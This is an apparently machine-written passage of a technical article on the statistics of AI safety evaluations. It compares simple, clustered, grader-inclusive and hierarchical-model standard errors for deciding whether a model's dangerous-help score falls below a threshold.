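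The formula adds up the deviations within each group and then squares the sum. If the items in a group are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the simple standard error. If they all deviate together, the group counts as one observation. Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the simple one for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

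When items come in groups of equal size $m$ and scores in the same group have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. If the 100 items in the example were 20 scenarios in five versions each, the upper bound would rise above 0.50 once $\rho$ exceeded about 0.35. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a correlation of 0.74 between mathematics problems built from the same template, but only 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software repository. The first value would raise the upper bound in the example to 0.517, and the second to 0.482.

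Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and compared one small model's score on each set with its score on the full pool. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the full-pool score in only 51% of draws. Resampling whole templates, which is the bootstrap version of clustering, raised this coverage to 85%. For sets of 40 programming tasks from two repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage. With a single repository, coverage was zero because one group can't show how groups differ.

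Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ from other data and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the sets from 10 templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The correction works, but unlike the simple method, it requires a variance component from outside the evaluation. Qiu also cautions that $\rho$ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

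### Small samples and scores near zero

The upper bound also assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this in *Position* on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 right-or-wrong items. Even with 100 items, normal intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. On small evaluations with grouped questions, clustered normal intervals also contained the true score too rarely, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups contained it at the intended rate at every sample size.

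The normal method fails most clearly at the ends of the scale, where a safe model's score should be. If a model refuses all 100 dangerous requests, every item average is zero, so the standard error and the upper bound are zero too. Yet a model that helps with 2% of such requests would also refuse all 100 in about 13% of evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which calculates the variance at each candidate true score instead of at the observed one, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For zero successes in 100, these give one-sided upper bounds of 0.026 and 0.029 (exact binomial bounds are another option). With a threshold of 0.02, the normal method would therefore classify the score as below the threshold, but neither alternative would.

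The choice of method hardly matters near the middle of the scale. For 44 successes in 100 single right-or-wrong scores, the normal and Wilson upper bounds are both 0.522. Neither of the recommended methods applies directly to the invented example, because they take one right-or-wrong score per item and the example has averages of nine graded scores. The simulations by Zhou and colleagues are closer to the example, with 99 items and five runs of each. Normal intervals computed from the item averages contained the true score in 92.7% to 94.9% of cases, and the lowest figure came from a simulated model that scored about 81%, far from the middle. The normal approximation may therefore make the example's bound slightly too low, but the bound is 0.021 below the threshold, which leaves room for a small error.

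### What repeated runs buy

If the simple standard error is too large, the easiest response seems to be to run each item more often. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this helps on a code benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. They graded the 15,840 resulting programs with LeetCode's own tests, so there was almost no grading noise, apart from occasional differences in timing.

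For each model they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between problems:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}$$

Repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance, so even with unlimited runs the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$ times its single-run value. With the fuller of the two prompts, the ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models with comparable settings. Unlimited runs could therefore narrow the intervals by at most 23% for the most variable model, 14% for the median one and 2% for the most consistent. These reductions are small because, on average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

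These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which makes responses fairly predictable. Zhou and colleagues expect a higher limit where more problems are moderately difficult. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can be much less consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, at two temperatures. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies that run noise made up about half the variance of its single-run score, so unlimited runs could narrow its interval by nearly 30%.

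Consistency also depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately tested a mid-range model that was inconsistent enough to expose variation, and reports mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 test cases. By contrast, in *cua-speedrun* (2026), the much stronger GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42 of 50 computer-use tasks in all five runs and never fully solved another six. An assessor cannot assume either pattern for a new model, and needs to run each item a second or third time to find out how consistent it is.

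In the invented example, the intraclass correlation is about 0.54 after averaging over graders, lower than for any of Zhou and colleagues' 14 models. Repetition should therefore help more here than it did on their benchmark. But doubling the runs from three to six, which takes 300 extra responses, lowers the standard error only from 0.0236 to 0.0222, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 0.0208. Using those 300 responses to run 100 new items three times each would lower it to 0.0167.

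New items can be expensive, though, especially when experts in chemistry or biology have to write them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget:

$$n_r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}} \times \frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

Three runs per item are best if a new item costs about eleven times as much as generating and grading one response, given the example's variance components averaged over the three graders.

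Miller advises against removing run noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word. In his example of true-or-false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero each chance becomes a certain success or a certain failure, so all the run noise turns into differences between items, which repeated runs cannot reduce. The change may also shift the average score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent still differed by several points at temperature zero. A simpler objection for safety evaluations is that users will use the model at its normal temperature.

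### The objection about new graders

The main objection to the simple standard error is that a new set of graders might score the same responses differently. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language-teaching skills, shows how easy this is to overlook. It follows Miller's formula and includes its judge's variation in the within-task term, which it then divides by the number of tasks. This is correct if the judge's scoring is inconsistent from one response to the next, but not if it is lenient in general.

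If the assessor in the example had used only the most lenient of the three graders, whose average was about 0.49, the simple method would have given an upper bound of about 0.53 and the verdict would not have been "below". With only the most severe grader, whose average was about 0.39, the bound would have been about 0.43 for the same model responses.

Defenders of the simple standard error can reply that each of those bounds is correct for the score its own grader would give over all similar items, so an assessor who names the graders and claims nothing about new ones has not overstated the result. This is a good reply when the grader is a language model with a fixed version and instructions, because anyone who doubts the result can run the same grader again. It is weaker when the graders are three people hired for one evaluation, since the next assessor will probably have to hire others.

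How well the reply protects a threshold decision depends on how the developer chose the 0.50 threshold. If the developer chose it after these same graders had scored responses of known danger, their severity shifted the threshold and the score together, so its effect largely cancels. Otherwise, three severe graders could bring a dangerous model's score below the threshold, and the simple standard error would not account for their severity.

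## The view that graders and prompts must be counted as sampled

Most people who rely on a safety verdict want to know whether the model is below the threshold, regardless of who graded it. They would expect the same answer from three other competent graders, or from the same graders working to slightly different instructions. Generalizability theory defines the true score to reflect this expectation. The analyst first lists the items, graders and wordings that would have been equally acceptable, which the theory calls the universe of admissible observations. The true score is the average over that universe, and the graders who took part are a sample from it.

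On this definition, a verdict of "below" should still hold if the graders or the wording changed, so the standard error has to include the variation that such a change would cause. The wording includes both the requests to the model under test and the instructions to the graders. The wording of the instructions matters most when the graders are language models.

### Absolute and relative error

Suppose two models have true scores of 0.52 and 0.58, and a panel of graders scores models 0.05 too low on average. Ignoring other errors, the assessor observes 0.47 and 0.53. The order of the models and the gap between them are still correct, but the first model now appears to be below the threshold of 0.50 when it is actually above it.

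The panel's severity cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, provided that the graders are equally severe on both. It does not cancel when a score is compared with a threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number that no grader has scored, so the whole five points remain in the absolute error. The same is true of a prompt wording that makes every model look more or less dangerous.

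A developer can make a threshold decision partly relative by using a reference model's score as the threshold and having the same graders score both models. Messing notes that AILuminate's grades work this way, since they depend on how a model's violation rate compares with a reference model's. A severe panel then lowers both rates. The developer still needs another way to establish how dangerous the reference model is.

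### Total evaluation error

Messing's framework is the most developed version of this view for language models. Its name, total evaluation error, comes from total survey error, an approach that treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. With $n_w$ wordings of the graders' instructions, and leaving out the terms for temperature, its formula for the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×grader}}}{n_i n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording×grader}}}{n_w n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{n_i n_w n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{n_i n_w n_g n_c}$$

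Here $n_c$ is the number of repeated calls to each grader. The cell term covers variation specific to one combination of item, wording and grader, and the repeat term covers the grader's inconsistency from call to call. Adding items does not reduce the terms for wording, graders and their interaction, because $n_i$ is not in their divisors.

Messing applied the formula to 36 AILuminate prompts from 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Four models answered them, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. After dropping three refusals, Messing had 141 responses and counted each as an item. Three language models judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeated calls. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the variance came mainly from borderline responses on which the judges disagreed. The table gives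 the main shares of the variance of the average.

| Source | Share of variance | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% | No |
| Items within hazard categories | 20.8% | Yes |
| Items by judges | 16.7% | Yes |
| Wordings by judges | 12.4% | No |
| Wordings | under 0.5% | No |

The first and fourth rows account for 56% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would lower the standard error by at most about a quarter, because the square root of 0.56 is about 0.75.

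The last two rows show that rewording the instructions made some judges stricter and others more lenient, but did not make the group stricter overall. These shifts partly cancel in a panel, but a single judge's scores include that judge's full shift. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which rewording one judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harm by up to 20 points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also found effects of wording in a small test of ten questions and two judges from one provider. In 25% of cases, a second set of instructions with the same meaning changed which of two responses the judge preferred in most trials. However, the responses were close in quality, so these preferences were easy to reverse.

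The three terms that involve judges made up 73% of the variance with the full panel, and between 68% and 83% after Messing removed any one of the three judges, so no single judge produced the result. But the shares depend on the number of items. The 141 responses came from four models, and an assessor testing only one of them would have about 36. The item terms would then be about four times as large, and the judges' own share would fall to roughly a fifth. With AILuminate's official set of 12,000 prompts, the item terms would almost disappear and the judges' share would be at least 70%. Messing's design had only one response from each model to each prompt, so it could not separate variation between runs from variation between items.

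The case for counting graders is much weaker when the scoring leaves little room for judgment. Messing also analyzed MMLU, a multiple-choice test that software scores against an answer key. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. An assessor whose evaluation has clear right answers may therefore lose little by ignoring wording. Larger changes to the prompt can matter much more. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points.

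### More items can make the verdict less reliable

Adding items shrinks the simple standard error, which counts only items and runs, but it does not reduce the error from a small panel of graders. Suppose that the true variance component for graders is 0.0027, as in the example, and that a model's true score is exactly 0.50. An assessor who uses the simple standard error intends to declare such a model below the threshold in 5% of evaluations. With three graders, the actual rate would be about 15% with 100 items and 35% with 1,000. It approaches 50% as the number of items grows, because the verdict then depends almost entirely on whether the three graders are severe or lenient.

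Messing demonstrated the same effect by simulation. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, the simulated evaluation used one judge, one wording and one temperature, each chosen at random, and ignored the variation these choices add. Its 95% intervals contained the true score in 45% of simulations with 20 items and in only 5% with 2,000. Averaging over three wordings raised coverage to about 52%, adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures raised it to the intended 95%. These percentages are illustrative because Messing had rescaled the variance components to make wording, temperature and judge equally important. The decline in coverage as items are added does not depend on that rescaling, and Messing also found it in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses.

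In Messing's two applications with subjective scoring, safety and political ideology, the simple standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that counted all the sources of variance. In the invented example, the simple standard error is 38% smaller.

Messing projected the standard error of 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark and the number of calls each would need. The baseline used one judge and one wording, with each of the 141 responses judged once. Three judges and three wordings would require nine times as many calls and lower the standard error by 49%. Using all five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many calls as the baseline, but would lower the standard error by only another 5%. Without adding calls to the baseline, an assessor could lower its standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges. The most efficient use of extra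 calls on this benchmark was therefore to add a few judges and wordings, and Messing found little benefit beyond about 1,000 calls.

To find the best design for another evaluation, Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings, two judges and three repeated calls, or about 540 calls in all. Such a pilot can show where extra money would help most, and Messing reports that the ranking of possible improvements carries over to a full evaluation even when the sizes of the components change. Messing's claim that a small pilot is also enough to estimate proper confidence intervals is doubtful for a threshold decision that counts judges as sampled, because two judges give only one degree of freedom for the differences between them. By the chi-square calculation, the true mean square could be anywhere from a fifth to about a thousand times the observed one.

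### How much language models differ in severity

Three judges are too few to show how much judges in general differ. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested twelve judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The judges scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that was no longer available when the English scoring began.

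The Portuguese essays were practice answers for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On the same essays, the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance of single scores, more than any other source except the essays themselves. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

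Researchers normally check an automated grader by measuring how well its scores correlate with human scores, which does not detect this. All twelve judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding 100 points to every score a judge gives would leave its correlation unchanged, so a good correlation does not show that the judge's scores are at the right level to compare with a threshold.

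We can also use these figures to check whether the invented example is realistic. If severity follows a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of twelve judges differ by about 3.3 standard deviations on average. A gap of 219 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 67, or 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example's graders have a standard deviation of 0.052, so they agree slightly better than Sunkavalli's judges. If their standard deviation were 0.067, the example's upper bound would rise from 0.503 to about 0.515, using the normal factor of 1.645. If they were as close in severity as the two trained human raters, the bound would be 0.479, the same as with the graders fixed.

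Marking essays is a different task from judging dangerous help, and the twelve models included several cheap ones. A developer who uses only its best models with detailed instructions may get closer agreement. But even with an official marking scheme of five criteria, Sunkavalli's judges differed by more than a fifth of the scale.

### The example with graders counted

With the three graders counted as a sample, the example's upper bound is 0.503, or 0.518 after Satterthwaite's correction, so the assessor can no longer declare the score below 0.50.

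An assessor who wants a clearer answer can use the variance components for a design study. The table shows the projected bound for several larger or rearranged evaluations, assuming that the components stay the same and the observed average is again 0.44. All the bounds use Satterthwaite's correction.

| Design | Scores needed | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
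| 100 items, 3 runs, 3 graders | 900 | 0.038 | 4.6 | 0.518 |
| 100 items, 6 runs, 3 graders | 1,800 | 0.037 | 4.3 | 0.518 |
| 200 items, 3 runs, 3 graders | 1,800 | 0.034 | 3.2 | 0.519 |
| Unlimited items, 3 graders | Unlimited | 0.030 | 2 | 0.528 |
| 100 items, 3 runs, 6 graders | 1,800 | 0.031 | 19.7 | 0.494 |
| 100 items, 1 run, 9 graders | 900 | 0.032 | 55 | 0.494 |

Doubling the number of scores by adding graders brings the bound below the threshold, but adding runs or items instead does not lower it. The last design needs no more scores than the original, because it collects a third as many responses and has nine people or language models grade each one.

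The bound is higher with unlimited items than with 100, even though the extra items reduce the standard error from 0.038 to 0.030. The assessor can estimate the remaining error only from three grader averages, with two degrees of freedom, so the factor that multiplies the standard error rises from about 2.05 to 2.92. If the assessor knew how much graders differ (a grader component of 0.0027), the factor would be 1.645 and the bound would be 0.489 instead of 0.528.

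More graders reduce the error and make it easier to estimate. The projection of 0.494 is still fragile because it relies on the same estimate of 0.0027. If the true component were twice as large, which data from three graders could not rule out, the bound for six graders would be about 0.51.

How small panels are treated can matter as much as whether graders are counted at all. Messing's formula divides the squared deviations between judges by the number of judges rather than by one fewer, so, like ordinary maximum likelihood, it underestimates the spread in a small panel. With the normal factor, it would give the example an upper bound of 0.497 and the verdict "below", even though it is designed to include grader error. In the earlier version of the paper, Messing acknowledges a related problem, which is that 95% intervals contain the true score only 80% to 90% of the time when a factor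 has as few as three levels. Messing's remedy there is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to see how much the estimates vary.

The example has no wording component because the assessor used one wording throughout, but wording could still affect the score. If rewording the requests typically moved the average by three points, the component would be 0.0009. With a single wording, its full value would be added to the variance of the average. That is as much as the three graders add together, and it would raise the bound with the normal factor from 0.503 to 0.520. Using a different wording for each of the three runs would reduce this contribution to 0.0003 without more responses, and would give the assessor at least a rough idea of whether wording matters.

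### Whether chosen graders can count as a sample

An assessor who picks three strong language models as judges, or hires three chemists, has not drawn them at random. Messing therefore classifies judges as fixed, and concedes that intervals that include the spread between judges are too cautious when the conclusion concerns only the panel used. In simulations with a fixed panel, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 99% to 100% of the time.

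Counting graders as sampled can make it harder to show that a safe model is below the threshold. In the example, suppose that the developer defines a model as safe if its true score with these three graders is below 0.50, and that the model's true score with them is 0.44. With the simple standard error, the assessor would correctly declare the model below 0.50 in about 82% of evaluations. With the standard error that counts graders as sampled, and the same normal factor, the assessor would do so in about 45%.

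The same objection applies to items, though. Experts write dangerous requests or select them from earlier tests, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible ones, yet even defenders of the simple standard error treat them as a sample. Treating either factor as random means that the assessor would have accepted other levels in place of those used, and has no reason to expect them to give systematically different scores. For graders, this reasonably describes three chemists hired from a longer list of qualified applicants, but not a single model that the developer trained for this purpose and will use in every later evaluation.

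Deliberate choice can also make the estimated spread between graders too small. Judges from one provider may share a blind spot, and Messing's earlier version points out that averaging over judges does not remove a bias they share. Trying several graders before choosing one can do more harm. If a developer tested ten graders with the example's spread and kept only the most severe, the score would be about eight points too low on average. No standard error calculated from the chosen grader would reveal this, so the assessor needs to name the panel before seeing any scores.

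The choice of panel can change the variance components. Messing's earlier version compares three panels on the safety benchmark. Disagreement about particular items made up 23.8% of the total variance with a panel of mixed ability, 28.3% with three open-weight models, and 60.6% with three leading commercial models. Strong judges may therefore disagree more about difficult cases than a mixed panel does, so selecting judges carefully may not reduce the disagreement.

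Sunkavalli's results weaken the strongest argument for a fixed panel, which is that anyone can rerun a language model with the same version and instructions. One model became unavailable during the study because its provider restricted access to it. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, the average score changed by more than chance would explain, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If the provider replaces the grader that a developer's threshold depends on, the next assessor will have to use a different one, even if the first report called the grader fixed. A developer can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the grading model.

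An assessor can also reduce the disputed term by correcting for each grader's severity, using anchor responses whose proper score is known. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. (In a danger evaluation, scores that are too low would instead pass a dangerous model.) The correction did not remove disagreements about particular essays.

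In the example, suppose each grader scores 100 anchor responses. The error left in each grader's estimated severity has a variance of (0.010 + 0.020)/100 = 0.0003, compared with 0.0027 before the correction. With three graders, their contribution to the variance of the average score falls from 0.0009 to 0.0001. If the corrected average were still 0.44, the upper bound with the normal factor would be 0.482, and the verdict would be "below" even with graders counted as sampled. The assessor would need 300 extra scores and a reliable set of correct answers for the anchors. The correction also assumes that a grader is as severe on the new model's responses as on the anchors.

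## The view that all results should be fitted in one statistical model

With anchor responses, an assessor can use scores on other material to learn how severe each grader is. A more ambitious version of this idea fits one regression to every available score, from all models, items and graders, and uses it to calculate the score of the model under test. Keller and colleagues propose this for benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published two Bayesian versions.

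### Adding effects on the log-odds scale

The score equation in the invented example adds effects directly to the score. With right-or-wrong scores, this can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. A generalized linear mixed model instead adds the effects to the log-odds of the probability $p$, which are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ and can take any value. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and 0.18 has log-odds of about −1.5.

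Let $p_{mig}$ be the probability that grader $g$ finds dangerous help in a response by model $m$ to item $i$. A simple version of the regression is

$$\log\frac{p_{mig}}{1-p_{mig}} = \beta_m + u_i + v_g, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{item}}), \quad v_g \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{grader}})$$

Here $\beta_m$ is the model's general tendency to help, $u_i$ is how easily item $i$ elicits help, and $v_g$ is how readily grader $g$ counts a response as help. The regression has no residual term because it treats each score as a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, which also determines the score's variance. If several graders read the same response, the analyst also needs an effect for each response, and can add interactions in the same way.

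Psychologists have long used a related equation, the many-facet Rasch model, to separate the quality of a piece of work from the severity of its rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this model to human and language-model ratings of summaries and adds an effect for the aspect of quality being rated. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), researchers in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the equation, whereas most statisticians would change the equation if the data did not fit.

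### What other models' results add

Suppose a developer has a bank of 400 items, all of which many earlier models have answered, and the new model answers only 100. Those 100 may happen to elicit help unusually easily. The earlier results would show this, and the regression would correct for it.

In the invented example, the variance component for items is 0.040. Suppose that 0.030 of this is common to all models and 0.010 is specific to the new one. If there are enough earlier results to estimate the common part precisely, it averages out over 400 items instead of 100. The items then contribute 0.030/400 + 0.010/100 = 0.000175 to the variance of the average, down from 0.000400. With the three graders fixed, the upper bound falls from 0.479 to 0.470.

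This gain disappears if every model has answered the same 100 items, because then there is no evidence about whether those items are typical of the wider population. A regression can still give narrower intervals than a simple average, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution of item effects or by pooling variance estimates across models.

The regression can also estimate how severe the three graders are relative to many other graders, if they have all marked earlier models' responses. This estimate replaces the separate anchor responses but relies on the same assumption about severity.

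### NIST's test on 22 models

NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, NIST reports the widest intervals for the simple average, narrower ones for an average over repeated trials and the narrowest for the mixed model. The three methods gave similar accuracy estimates. Keller and colleagues also report correct estimates with less uncertainty in simulations.

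According to NIST, this result requires the mixed model to be well specified, and the analyst can check some of its assumptions. In the simple equation above, the extra assumptions are that effects add up on the log-odds scale, that item effects are normally distributed, and that an item that is hard for one AI model is equally hard for the others. Including an interaction between AI models and items would relax the last assumption.

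The narrower intervals on real benchmarks are weak evidence by themselves, because nobody knows the true generalized accuracy and a narrow interval can miss it. Simulations can test whether the intervals contain the true value, but only for the kinds of data the analyst simulates. The three benchmarks also have answer keys, so their results provide little evidence about graders, which account for 62% of the variance in the invented example.

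The regression can also show where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. NIST found more variation between questions on the table task, so an assessor could gain more from new questions there. It found more inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question on the argument task, so repeated runs could help more there.

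### Graders and overall scores in the UK institute's regressions

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's first method, which deals with graders. In its invented example, a researcher scores language-model answers from 1 to 10 and wants to know whether she can trust an automated grader. The regression places each answer on a continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints that divide the scale into the ten scores. An answer's position is the sum of effects for the grader, the model, the item and the interaction between grader and item. Another version includes an interaction between grader and model, to detect graders that favour their own developer's models.

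All the data are simulated, so the results show what the method can detect, not how real graders behave. In one simulation, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which suggests very poor grading. Agreement rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues adjusted for how severe each grader was overall. The graders had mostly judged the answers alike but used different parts of the scale. Adding more items does not reduce this kind of disagreement.

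An assessor who uses this regression must choose carefully which score to compare with the threshold. The intercept is the average over the graders in the data, so with one human and one automated grader it lies halfway between their average scores. If the developer set the threshold using human scores, the assessor should calculate the score that human graders would give and use that instead of the intercept.

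Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) address thresholds more directly in *HiBayES*, the institute's second method. They ask whether a 25% threshold should lead anyone to treat a model that scores 24.9% as harmless and one that scores 25.1% as risky. They propose estimating a full posterior distribution for the score, from which an assessor can calculate the probability that the score is below the threshold.

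An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows that the verdict can depend on how the score is defined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. The average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The regression gives the two domains equal weight, so its overall score is about two thirds. If the threshold were 70%, the item average would be above it and the regression's score below it. Luettgau and colleagues consider the item average an overestimate, but it is correct if the developer defined the true score as the average over items in those proportions.

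### The typical item and the average over items

The log-odds scale creates a trap for threshold decisions. Suppose that the regression gives a model a log-odds mean of −1.5 and that the standard deviation between items is 2. On a typical item, where the item effect is zero, the model's success rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} = 0.18$$

The average success rate over all items is much higher. An item one standard deviation easier than typical has log-odds of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.62, which is 44 points above the typical rate. An item one standard deviation harder has log-odds of −3.5 and a success rate of 0.03, only 15 points below it. The easy items therefore raise the average more than the hard items lower it. Averaging over the whole normal distribution gives

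$$\int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-1.5+2z)}}\,\phi(z)\,dz \approx 0.285$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. A common shortcut, which multiplies the log-odds mean by a shrinking factor, gives 0.27. Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016), in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, point out that such factors are only approximate.

With a threshold of 0.25, the typical-item rate is below the threshold and the average is above it. The average is the right figure for most safety decisions because it is the share of all such requests that the model would help with. A simple average of scores estimates this figure. The typical-item rate does not show that the model would help more often than not with about 23% of the items.

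An assessor who uses the wrong rate can reach the wrong decision even with an upper bound. With 100 items and many runs of each, the log-odds mean would have a standard error of about 0.2. Its upper limit would be −1.5 + 1.645 × 0.2 = −1.17, which converts to a success rate of 0.24. The assessor would conclude that the model's rate is below 0.25, although the model helps with more than 28% of dangerous requests.

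The analyst can avoid this by averaging over the item effects after converting to probabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help novices with biology, does this by simulation. The average is then correct if the estimated spread between items is correct. With the same log-odds mean, the average would be 0.22 if the standard deviation between items were 1, and 0.33 if it were 3. A mistake in the item component can therefore move the score across the threshold, whereas in the invented example's score equation it affects only the standard error.

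Gory and colleagues argue that the variance of a random effect cannot be estimated from a single right-or-wrong response per effect, unless the assumed equation supplies the information. This is why repeated runs matter. With one model and one run per item, an analyst who only needs the average can calculate it without a regression.

### How shrinkage can hide a dangerous model

So far $\beta_m$ has been a separate number for each model. The analyst can instead treat the models as random draws from a population, in which case the regression pulls each model's estimate towards the average of the others. This is called shrinkage. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of the method in economics, give the formula for normally distributed estimates:

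$$\text{pooled estimate} = \lambda\,\bar{Y} + (1-\lambda)\,M, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

Here $M$ is the average true score of the models and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of those scores. The less precise a result is, the further it moves towards $M$.

Suppose earlier models had an average true score of 0.30 in the invented evaluation. The new model has an observed average of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.038, with graders counted as sampled. The table shows how the assumed spread between models affects the upper bound, using the factor 1.645 and treating $M$ and $\tau$ as known. The last column gives the chance of wrongly declaring a model "below" when its true score is exactly 0.50.

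| Assumed spread between models ($\tau$) | Weight on the model's own result | Pooled estimate | Upper bound | Chance of a wrong "below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 52% | 0.373 | 0.419 | 99% |
| 0.08 | 81% | 0.414 | 0.471 | 26% |
| 0.16 | 95% | 0.432 | 0.494 | 8% |
| No pooling | 100% | 0.440 | 0.503 | 5% |

Even the mildest pooling in the table changes the verdict to "below". With a spread of 0.08, the assessor would pass a model exactly at the threshold in about a quarter of evaluations instead of one in twenty.

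Defenders of pooling can reply that such models are rare. If new models resemble earlier ones and $\tau$ is 0.08, a true score of 0.50 is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one model in a hundred would have a true score that high. Pooling also makes estimates more accurate on average. In Hull and Kolesár's data on schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, shrinkage reduced the estimated mean squared error of school quality estimates by 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools.

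But Hull and Kolesár also show that shrinkage increases the expected squared error for any unit whose true value is more than $\sqrt{2+\mathrm{SE}^2/\tau^2}$ standard deviations from the average. With a spread of 0.08, this is about 1.5 standard deviations, so shrinkage increases the expected error for models with true scores above 0.42. This group includes every model whose true score is above the threshold. A school district may accept larger errors for a few unusual schools in return for better estimates overall, but the purpose of a safety evaluation is to find the unusual models.

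A new model may also not be a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. Developers usually release a model because it is more capable than its predecessors, so its score may well be higher for reasons the earlier average does not reflect. An analyst could pull the estimate towards a trend rather than the average, but the verdict would then depend on the forecast.

### Weaker priors, checks and separate means

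One response is to use a prior that allows models to differ more. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive separate effects for the prior on the common average and the assumed spread around it. With a vague prior on the common average, the data determine where that average lies, but the new model's estimate is still pulled towards it. Only a wider spread between models weakens the pull. In the invented example, this spread, $\tau$, would have to reach about 0.30 before the upper bound rose to 0.50. That is slightly wider than the spread of models scattered evenly over the whole scale, so the prior would contain almost no information about where the new model should be.

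Priors in published examples can be much tighter than this. When Luettgau and colleagues compare two models, their prior for the spread between them puts 95% of its weight below 0.20 on the log-odds scale, or about five percentage points near a score of 50%. They defend mildly informative priors on the grounds that analysts state them openly and others can criticise them. Even so, two models provide very little evidence for correcting a prior about how much models differ. Fairall and Glinnan recommend reporting results for a range of pooling strengths, as the table above does. If the verdict changes within that range, it depends on the choice of prior.

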